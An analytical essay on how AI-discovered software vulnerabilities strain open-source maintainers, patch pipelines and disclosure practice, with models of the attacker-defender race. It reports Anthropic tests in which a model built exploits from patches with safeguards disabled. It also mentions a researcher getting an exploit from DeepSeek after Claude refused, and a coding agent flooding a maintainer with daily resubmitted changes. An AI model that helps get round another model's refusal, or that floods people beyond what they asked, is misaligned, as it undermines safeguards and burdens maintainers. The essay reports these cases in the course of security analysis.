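Maintainers were thus pickier about security changes, and much more so when an agent wrote them. Agents' security changes also drew more than twice as many review comments as their other changes. Changes that repaired a specific vulnerability had the lowest acceptance rate, 53.9%, and these are the type most like the patches AI companies now want to send.

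Size seems to explain much of the gap between agents' security changes and their other work. Siddiq and colleagues used the length of the description as a stand-in for size. When the description was under 36 words, maintainers accepted 86.4% of agents' security changes, about the same as for other changes. When it was over 69 words, they accepted 53.4%, and the median decision took 16.5 hours. Three-quarters of the security changes had descriptions this long. Small patches may be easier to accept, but they may also tend to address simpler problems.

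The time to a decision is a poor guide to the reviewer's work because it includes any hours the change spent waiting. Half of Codex's security changes had a decision within about four minutes, which is suspiciously short, and maintainers accepted 87% of those they decided on. Developers start Codex themselves, so the person who approved the change was probably often the one who had asked for it. Four in five of Copilot's security changes responded to an issue the project had already recorded. These acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of how maintainers would treat patches from strangers for flaws they have never heard of.

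*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower filter and found 675 security changes. Projects had merged 52% and rejected 32%, and 15% were still open. Excluding the open ones, the acceptance rate was 62%, almost the same as the other group's, as expected since both used the same data.

The researchers then read the discussions of the 219 rejected changes. In 39% of cases, the maintainer gave no reason. Another 12% were closed after a period of inactivity, often automatically. 10.5% introduced bugs or broke the way other programs use the code, 6% had a poor design, and 4% failed tests or lacked them. Maintainers explicitly cited distrust of AI-written code in about four rejections. A ready-made patch helps little if nobody has time to look at it, which may be what happened to many of the changes closed without comment.

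Changes that included test code had about half the odds of acceptance, after allowing for size and other factors. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the AI-written tests were unconvincing. If so, adding tests to a patch could give the reviewer more to read without making the decision easier.

Reviewers also let possible security problems through. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for risky patterns, before and after each change. They found that 14% of the accepted changes added at least one new warning, compared with 13% of the rejected ones. Semgrep raises false alarms, so many of the warnings may have been harmless. But if reviewers had been rejecting risky code, the rejected changes should have added warnings noticeably more often.

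All these changes date from before the autumn of 2025, and today's agents write better code. But some of the reasons for rejection, such as inactivity, have little to do with code quality and may be no less common now.

### Why a company can review more

A company may cope with far more AI-written code than a volunteer project can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

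This is encouraging, but reversals mostly reflect mistakes that somebody noticed. A patch that leaves a vulnerability open can go unnoticed for years, as curl's SOCKS5 flaw did. The study also covers programming in general, where most changes are not security fixes.

The company also controlled both sides of the process. It could pay people to review code, and reviewers could ask a colleague to explain a change. It had also decided that it wanted more code. A volunteer project has none of these advantages when a stranger sends it a patch. Volunteers like those on curl's security team may have only a few hours a week, and nobody can order them to work more. Meanwhile, the number of published vulnerabilities has more than doubled in a year, to 88,601 by October 29, and Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that the people who handle vulnerabilities in open-source software are mostly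 unpaid.

### Paying for help and sharing the work

Paid triage has the best evidence behind it. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, paid researchers checked every report, and maintainers soon fixed more than half of the flaws. An earlier project took a similar approach with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation program that funds open-source security. OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* describes how a team examined 1,079 projects in four months of 2023 and submitted 168 bug reports, some with fixes. Maintainers had accepted about 45% of the reports when the team published its results. They particularly valued the fixes, which saved them time. Neither project had a comparison group, so some of the success may come from the choice of software.

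Triage that finders pay for reduces the number of bad reports but not the work on good ones. Anthropic has yet to report thousands of flaws that its reviewers have confirmed. Another option is to pay the maintainers. The platform huntr pays both the people who report flaws and the maintainers who fix them, according to *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025). Payment could give maintainers more hours for this work if they would otherwise take other paid work, but not if they have a full-time job and no free evenings.

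Several funders have increased their support since AI reports became a problem. In statements OpenSSF published, Amazon's cloud division said it was increasing its investment in Alpha-Omega, partly to give maintainers tools and expertise for handling AI reports. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in funding and cloud credits for GitHub's own fund, and work on its private reporting system to reduce low-quality reports.

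Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund consists of the $35 million in Claude credits mentioned earlier. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the grants will go to organizations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. They will also support work that protects projects against whole classes of attack. In the worked example, credits would mainly reduce the two hours of fixing, unless the organizations that receive them also supply people to do the assessment. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly, which can pay for people.

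Some projects also get money much more easily than others. The Linux Foundation had revenue of about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, had $2.4 million, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

Akrites and Gold Eagle are attempts to share the work among many organizations. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June 2026, and the US government launched Gold Eagle in July. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that Gold Eagle is meant to create a clearinghouse to receive reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinate the patches.

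A clearinghouse could help most by collecting finders' reports in one place and combining duplicates before maintainers see them. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The OpenSSL team said its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to 70. But at least five clearinghouse efforts began within about two months, and if these efforts don't coordinate, maintainers could get reports of the same flaw from several of them. There is no good evidence yet that any of them has reduced maintainers' work.

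AI review tools may make supplied patches more useful by removing the worst ones. If a reviewing model did as well on the imaginary team's patches as in Sarker and Lahiri's experiment, and about 42% of the patches were wrong, each fix would take the team an average of 1.9 hours, compared with 2.3 hours without the filter and two hours if it wrote every fix itself. That is very little gain over writing every fix, though better models would increase it. Such tools can also help after human review. At curl, they often find another problem or two after people have finished commenting.

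Project rules on AI contributions have less evidence in their favor. curl's disclosure rule soon stopped working because people no longer admitted to using AI. Mozilla's rule that a person must take responsibility at least gives reviewers someone to question. Limits on volume are easier to enforce. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a maintainer describes letting Google's coding agent Jules work on two projects during a vacation and returning to more than 120 proposed changes. Only about five were different, and the agent had resubmitted them every day because nobody had merged them. The agent had found real issues, but none of its changes was quite right. A cap on open changes from one sender would have saved the maintainer most of a morning's reading.

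## From a published fix to a protected machine

A fix to an open-source project usually becomes public when a developer adds it to the project's code, after a maintainer has accepted it. The project then includes the fix in a release, makers of products that depend on the project build that release into their products, and the owner of each machine installs the update. Attackers can study the fix throughout this period, which is called the patch gap.

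Firefox has one of the shorter gaps. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined 18 Firefox security fixes and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release. Firefox then downloads the update automatically, and the user only has to restart the browser. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, so outsiders normally see a change only when the company publishes the update, usually on the second Tuesday of the month.

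A hospital may wait much longer to update a medical device. Often only the manufacturer can change the device's software, and the hospital can take it out of service only at scheduled times. The manufacturer may also be waiting for someone else. Murphy and Stone give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The fix was simple, and web server operators installed it quickly. But many industrial control systems had built-in web servers, and their owners had to wait for the manufacturer to adopt the new version, rebuild the device's software and test it. This took weeks, and devices whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got the fix.

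Owners of old business systems sometimes miss a fix because they have lost track of their software. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications. Its staff finished patching within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it on May 13, went unnoticed until July 30, and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

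Updates can also stall when the process is automatic. Cloud software often runs in containers, which are packages built in layers, and different organizations may maintain different layers. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* describes an analysis of more than 750,000 container packages over six years. Of the flaws that had a fix, 78% remained exposed for more than 30 days. Some never got the fix. In 11% of cases, this was because the maintainers of a lower layer had abandoned it, often without clearly telling the people who built on it.

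### What attackers learn from a fix

Anyone who compares the old version of a program with the new one can see what the developers changed. An attacker can learn from this where the flaw was and often what kind of input triggers it, so the defenders have already done much of the attacker's search. The comparison is harder without the source code, but still possible.

A fix can also draw attention to similar flaws. In July 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software for organizations. Days later, according to Murphy and Stone, Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar flaw that the patch had not fixed.

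Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave users time to update. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. The security company Mandiant found, in a 2020 analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues, that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed flaws.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in June 2026, measured how much language models shorten this work. They gave each model a security patch and the program's vulnerable and repaired versions. The model first had to crash only the vulnerable version, to show it had found the right flaw, and then try to produce a working exploit.

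The Firefox test used patches for the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. An exploit succeeded if it read a secret file that JavaScript should not be able to reach. The Windows test used patches for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
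| Time until the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8, the next-best model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix for that first flaw 18 days before shipping it in Firefox 148. An attacker who started immediately with the same model could have had a working exploit for nearly all of that time.

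The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the update.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the lowest category. Companies that use these ratings to decide what to patch first may therefore leave some flaws open for too long.

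The laboratory conditions made the task easier than an actual attack. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript component as a separate program. In the full browser, an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape the restricted process that displays web pages. The model was also told that each change was a security fix and how serious Mozilla considered the flaw, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's code would have to pick out the fix from many ordinary changes.

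On Windows, the test machine ran the exact vulnerable version, and the researchers had set it up to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. All 21 flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the computer, so an attacker would first need another way in. In both cases, an attacker would also have to find vulnerable targets, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection.

Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. This overstates their results, since more than half the patches in each test led to no exploit. The only model that produced more than two exploits was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organizations. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards on its public models for the test. But attackers don't need an exploit for every patch, and newer models will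 probably succeed more often.

### How long installation takes

The best recent figures on patch installation come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-found vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The figures therefore show how well organizations were coping without that extra work.

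Organizations were already falling behind on patching. Verizon tracked how more than 13,000 of them handled flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a US government list of flaws that attackers have used. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, they had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a listed flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the number a typical organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

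The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Qualys researcher Abbasi (2026), attributes the decline to a larger volume of vulnerabilities, not to less effort. Qualys counts each vulnerable copy on each machine separately, and the number of copies grew from about 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organizations fixed more copies than ever, and the median time to fix one after detection stayed at nine days. But in 2025, 35% of copies were still unfixed 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The nine days probably cover only copies that do get fixed, each timed separately, while Verizon's 43 days seem to measure how long an organization takes to fix a flaw everywhere.

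About 9% of the copies had no prospect of being closed soon. Some flaws stay open for years. Orca Security, a cloud security company, reports that 46% of organizations are still exposed to the Log4j flaw disclosed in December 2021.

Abbasi concludes that more staff and tools cannot close the gap and that organizations need automated repair. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and in its own data some organizations do much better than others with the same public information. The more successful ones patch the flaws that are most likely to be attacked, and they do it before the government lists them. Across all organizations, this early patching rose by 30% in 2025, but the total number of vulnerable copies rose by 78%. The growing number of AI-found flaws will make it even harder to keep up.

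### Attacks before and after disclosure

Faster installation helps only if the attack comes after the patch. Google-owned Mandiant estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

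The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after a patch exists. Suppose they exploit one flaw 95 days before its patch and four others 15 days after theirs. The mean is minus seven days, but prompt patching could have stopped the attacks on those four. Google's count of zero-days that attackers used has also been fairly steady, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

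VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) separates the two kinds of attack more clearly. It covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

| Earliest known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE was published | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
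| More than a year later | 148 | 29.9% |

The share exploited by the day of publication was down from 28.9% in 2025. But attackers seem to be getting faster after publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

For about 61% of these flaws, the first known attack came more than a month after publication. An organization that patched within a month would usually have been ahead of the first attack, provided a patch was available. Some attacks probably began earlier but went unnoticed. Still, the figures do not fit well with the claim in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is shrinking the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". Anthropic's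 tests show that a model can work that fast, but most known attacks in early 2026 came more slowly.

Installing a patch can matter even when attackers found the flaw first. At least two groups exploited a SharePoint flaw before Microsoft released patches in July 2025, and three more exploited it afterward, according to Help Net Security. One of the groups used SharePoint flaws to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

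Only some intrusions begin with an exploited vulnerability. These made up 31% of the breaches in Verizon's report, up from 20% a year earlier, and 32% of Mandiant's cases. Kutscher does not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025 and attributes most of them to ordinary human and organizational failures.

### Fixes missing from the release

Sometimes a user installs every update and still doesn't get the fix. Many open-source projects support several versions at once because users cannot always move to the newest. Developers keep a separate copy of the code, called a branch, for each older version, as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) explains. They have to backport each security fix, which means adding it to every supported branch that needs it.

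Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for fixes that maintainers had added to a project's main code but left out of its latest release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says the search produced thousands of results, including serious flaws in well-known projects. It is unclear how many of these results an attacker could use.

Most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the record of the change often named the security advisory. Such references make the gap easy for an attacker to find. Nisimi blames a lack of time and automation. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so someone has to remember to copy each fix to those versions. Some projects had set up a label to start the process automatically, but either nobody applied it or the automation failed.

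### Less time in private

In October, InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI is making the embargo, the private period of coordinated disclosure, less useful. Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language.

Madhavapeddy's evidence came from a flaw in an OCaml project. Developers had shared a patch for discussion and would normally have released a fix within a week or two. Within about ten minutes, a website running the software was receiving requests that tested for the flaw, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Madhavapeddy then showed that AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem, using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier,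 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" to help attackers.

This is good evidence that developers can no longer safely discuss a security patch in public for a week before releasing it. It is weaker evidence against secret embargoes, because the attackers in this case had a clue to the flaw. Stanley (2026) similarly objected on a security mailing list in April that public AI services are slow and expensive, so a flaw that one person finds with a model may not be easy for others to find with the same model. Even so, Stanley planned to keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using public AI services to write fixes under embargo.

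Long embargoes also leave more time for leaks. In August 2026, the security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP that let an attacker run code on a website without logging in. Wiz reported its findings on August 24, but PHP's developers took four weeks to acknowledge the report and released fixes on October 21, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. Somebody had leaked the details, and exploits had been circulating since the night before the release. A faster response from PHP might have prevented the leak, though the leak is not evidence that AI lets attackers rediscover secret flaws.

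The same surge in reports delays official announcements. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in August that it had received more than 40 security reports in a month, compared with about 20 in its first ten years. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood had to release fixes without the numbers. Many organizations use those numbers to identify which of their systems need updating.

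### The organizations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone argued in August 2025 that these changes would do the most harm to trailing-edge organizations, which have old software and few security staff. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think most trailing-edge organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have more profitable targets.

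AI removes this protection in two ways. It makes each attack cheaper, so attackers can profit from firms that were not worth their time before. It also shortens the time between a patch and an exploit. A firm that takes two months to install a patch could therefore face more attackers, and sooner, even if its own security has not worsened.

WannaCry shows how much damage slow patching can do. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers two months after the patch came out and caused more than $4 billion in losses. But the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. Cheap exploits do not guarantee a profit, so the number of attacks may rise by less than their cost falls. Low profits may not deter attackers who mainly want to cause disruption.

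Murphy and Stone say AI will help software makers write fixes, but they say writing fixes was not what held most organizations back. Google's Project Zero reported that developers fixed 96.9% of its findings before the disclosure deadline. AI could also help slow organizations keep track of their software, which could have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. However, every company has a different mix of systems, and connecting new tools to them takes money and staff. Equifax had spent two years trying to modernize its security before the attack and still had not finished. If attacks increased sharply, many firms would also be trying to hire the same few experts at once.

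So far, the evidence supports Murphy and Stone's description of defenders better than their forecast of a surge in attacks. Verizon's figures show organizations falling further behind, but exploitation had already increased in 2025, before AI could explain much of it.

### Ways to shorten the gap

Automatic updates help most with phones, browsers and other products that can restart without causing trouble. A company can also move an old system to a cloud service whose operator installs the patches, but the company still has to maintain any of its own software that runs there.

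Installing every new version immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes put malicious code into popular libraries. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that half of organizations use new library versions within a day of release, and that this contributed to several large attacks in the past year. Waiting a few days gives other people time to notice a malicious release, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws that a genuine release fixes. One compromise is to install security fixes immediately and delay routine updates.

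Software makers can release fixes more often. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Microsoft can apply some Windows fixes without a restart. A weekly release comes too late if an attacker needs only an hour to build an exploit, but it cuts the time the attacker has to use it from weeks to days. Frequent releases do little for a hospital that can update its equipment only a few times a year, and they may add to its work by giving it more updates to test.

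AI-assisted backporting could help organizations that can't move to a new version. An agent studies the official fix, makes the smallest equivalent change to the older code and runs the tests. This should be easier than writing a patch from scratch, because the agent has a correct example to follow. But the older code may differ in ways that affect the fix, and its tests can miss mistakes, as with other AI patches. Root, a vendor, claims in promotional text carried by the newsletter tl;dr sec that agents now make backporting practical on a large scale. AI may be more immediately useful for finding missing backports, since maintainers can run the same kind of search as Nisimi.

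Some protections work without a patch, which makes them useful against zero-days and for equipment that nobody can update. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends isolating internet-facing servers and separating critical systems from the rest of the network. A hospital could put an old scanner on a network that only a few computers can reach, so an attacker would have to break into one of those first. The scanner would still be vulnerable, and the hospital would have to maintain the separation as staff and equipment changed.

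Monitoring can catch intruders who get past these barriers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to eventually give defenders a decisive advantage in monitoring, because defenders can observe their whole network while an attacker has to move through it to do damage. Today, many organizations cannot see enough of their networks for this to work. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network often cannot run security software. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on such devices, Mandiant found that intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

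## Weighing the gains of attackers and defenders

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. When a program has few flaws and attackers tend to find the same ones as defenders, each fix leaves attackers with fewer flaws to use. A fix makes little difference if the program has thousands of flaws and the two sides rarely find the same ones, and publishing it may even help attackers by showing them a flaw they would have missed. Researchers disagreed about which case describes real software long before AI could search for flaws.

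### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made the case for doubt. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it too and use it against people who have not installed the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case the attacker uses it secretly until somebody notices, and then the public attacks happen anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

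*p* × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw.

If secret attacks would cause $50,000 in losses and public ones $100,000, disclosure reduces expected losses only when *p* is above 67%. If faster updates cut the losses from public attacks to $10,000, the threshold falls to 17%. Rescorla therefore recommended automatic patching, and noted that disclosure becomes less attractive if attackers can quickly build tools from a published patch.

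Rescorla thought *p* was low. If researchers were using up a program's flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. But Rescorla saw no clear decline in the rate of discovery among about 1,400 flaws from a US government catalog. Even a calculation biased toward finding a decline implied that half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

The catalog did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* answered Rescorla with better dates. It traced each reported flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to the version that introduced it. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 62% had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

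People seemed to be using up the old flaws, but slowly. Half of those reported were found only after more than two and a half years, and the researchers estimated that about a third of the original flaws remained at the end. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so waning interest may explain some of the decline in reports. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure with age, although their developers did not necessarily write safer code.

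### How often two people find the same flaw

A more direct approach is to count rediscoveries, when separate people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017) did this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that their developers had kept secret. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reported that the share was 0.87% after 90 days, the usual disclosure window, and 40% after 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

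Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. Of the more than 2,600 flaws they examined, mainly in browsers and Android, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version gave higher rates for the two browsers. Its Chrome count included duplicates generated by Google's own testing software and repeated reports by the same person.

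The gap between the two studies is larger than it looks. People normally stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out, so most of the 12.7% must have built up over weeks or months. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Less than 1% of the flaws in the secret stockpile were rediscovered over a similar period. The stockpile's owners may have looked for flaws that were hard to find, while people hunting for rewards in Chrome often search the same code with similar tools.

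Neither study measures how often attackers find the flaws that defenders fix. Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public, so another government might have secretly held many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues counted only people who wanted the flaws fixed.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare, a government that finds a flaw has little reason to disclose it. But the same data weaken part of Rescorla's argument, which cited an estimate that attackers can use a flaw secretly for only about a month before it becomes known. If attackers can keep a flaw secret for years, secret attacks may do much more harm than Rescorla assumed, which makes disclosure more worthwhile.

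### When both sides search harder

AI lets both attackers and defenders search more for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. In their model, a program has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of these is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

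| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |

At first, more effort by both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, who is starting to leave few flaws for the attacker to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along half a border barely slows an attacker, who can march around it, but a wall twice as long covers the whole border.

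As the last row of the table shows, if one unknown flaw is enough for an attack, the defender has to find about 99 of the 100. If the defender has found only half of them, half of the flaws the attacker finds are still usable.

The model assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that two sides using automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, and showed that this overlap would help the defender. The model also leaves out new flaws that developers add. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated searching had an ambiguous short-term effect, but that it would favor defenders if defenders could find most flaws faster than developers added new ones.

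Another limitation, more important for patching, is that the model has only one round. It assumes that both sides finish searching before anyone attacks, and that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. These assumptions fit a company that scans its code before release. Once people are using the software, however, an attacker can strike while the defender is still searching, writing a fix or waiting for users to install it.

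### A race over one flaw

A simple model can include those delays. Suppose that in any month, attackers have a small, constant chance *a* of finding a particular flaw, and defenders have a chance *b*. The defenders find it first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). They then need *D* more months to write, release and install a patch, and the chance that attackers still haven't found the flaw by then is e^(−*aD*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that protection comes first:

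[*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × e^(−*aD*)

With assumed values of *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.02 and *D* = 3, defenders win the race 65% of the time. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast at finding flaws, but protection still takes three months, the figure drops to 49%. Defenders still find two-thirds of the flaws first, but attackers now find many of them before the patch is installed. Cutting *D* from three months to 0.3, or about nine days, brings the figure back to 65%. So when both sides find flaws faster by the same factor, defenders win less often unless they also install patches faster.

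The rates also affect when attacks happen. After a year at the slower rates, attackers or defenders have found about 30% of the flaws, and attackers have exploited about 11% of all flaws before users had protection. At the faster rates, those figures are 97% and 49%, so most of the attacks come in the first year. If developers added no new flaws, very few would be left to find after that.

A more realistic model also accounts for the fact that a patch may be wrong and that attackers usually find a flaw much faster once they can study a published fix. Suppose 75% of patches are correct, one of the three months is private and two are public, and attackers are five times as likely to find the flaw in a public month as in a private one. The next table shows the chance that a correct patch reaches the user before an attacker finds the flaw.

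| Situation | Original search rates | Both sides search ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 45% | 17% |
| Defenders double their search rate | 54% | 20% |
| Every patch is correct | 60% | 22% |
| The public period falls from two months to six days | 49% | 41% |

Correct patches help most when discovery is slow, because defenders usually have time to install them. When discovery is fast, quicker installation helps far more than anything else in the table, so a better patch-writing model would make little difference to a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year.

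The model describes what happens to a single flaw, not total harm. Attackers do not use every flaw they find, and some flaws matter much more than others. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently.

### What is known about the inputs

Nobody can observe the attackers' search rate directly. Before AI, outside discovery seems to have been slow, at least for secret flaws. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% a year is about 0.5% a month, a quarter of the 2% assumed for defenders above. A tenfold increase in the discovery rate since then is plausible for a well-staffed project, because Mozilla's monthly count of fixed security bugs rose by more than that between 2025 and April 2026. But much of that rise came from more staff time and wider searches, so it does not show that Mozilla became that much more likely to find any particular flaw.

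AI tools appear to find the same flaws often. For example, duplicate reports overwhelmed the Linux kernel's private security list. OpenAI's Codex Security also independently found vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed, but this single favorable example is weak evidence of the usual rate.

If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws. A fix is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have used, which is why Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this overlap would help defenders. But attackers are also more likely to find a flaw while defenders are still preparing the patch, so delay does more harm.

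curl's experience suggests that the overlap is far from complete. After Mythos and Codex Security had stopped finding anything there, Aisle's tool and Anthropic's scanner still turned up 11 vulnerabilities between them. An attacker with a different tool, or a different way of using the same one, might also find something the others missed. When one model stops finding flaws, it may have reached its own limit rather than the end of the supply.

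It is too early to tell whether AI is depleting the flaws in widely used programs. The curl and Firefox developers were still fixing many flaws in the autumn of 2026, but people were also searching much harder than before. Rescorla, Ozment and Schechter faced the same problem, since a rising count could mean that many flaws remain or only that more people are looking.

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. Perhaps the fixes arrived in time, or perhaps attackers would never have found most of these flaws anyway, in which case the fixes prevented little. The rate may also be ordinary. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its own list in the first half of 2026, while the public catalog probably gained around 50,000 entries. That is very roughly 1%, though many of the 495 were older flaws. At that rate, attackers would have exploited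 about four of the 442, so two is not clearly low. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed or not yet begun.

### New flaws from AI-written code

AI also helps developers write code, some of which will be vulnerable. Even agents meant to fix bugs sometimes add vulnerabilities, as OpenHands did. People add vulnerabilities too, so this doesn't show whether AI code is less secure than human code overall.

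The volume of code may matter as much as its quality. Suppose developers add ten flaws to a program each month, and defenders find and fix 2% of the open flaws each month. The number of open flaws will settle at 500, where defenders fix ten a month. If AI raises the monthly repair rate to 20%, the number settles at 50. But if AI also leads developers to add 50 flaws a month, it settles at 250. Defenders are still better off than they were before AI, but they lose much of the gain and have to fix 50 flaws a month instead of ten to keep the total from rising. At a project like curl, people would have to assess all 50.

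The OpenBSD study gives some reason to worry about rapid change. About 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first, and 62% of the reported flaws dated from the first version. Old code had roughly its proportional share of the flaws, and that share could fall only because people had years to find them. If AI encourages developers to replace code every few months, less of it will last long enough to get that scrutiny. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of new code in a version and the number of flaws it added, but they had data for only eight versions.

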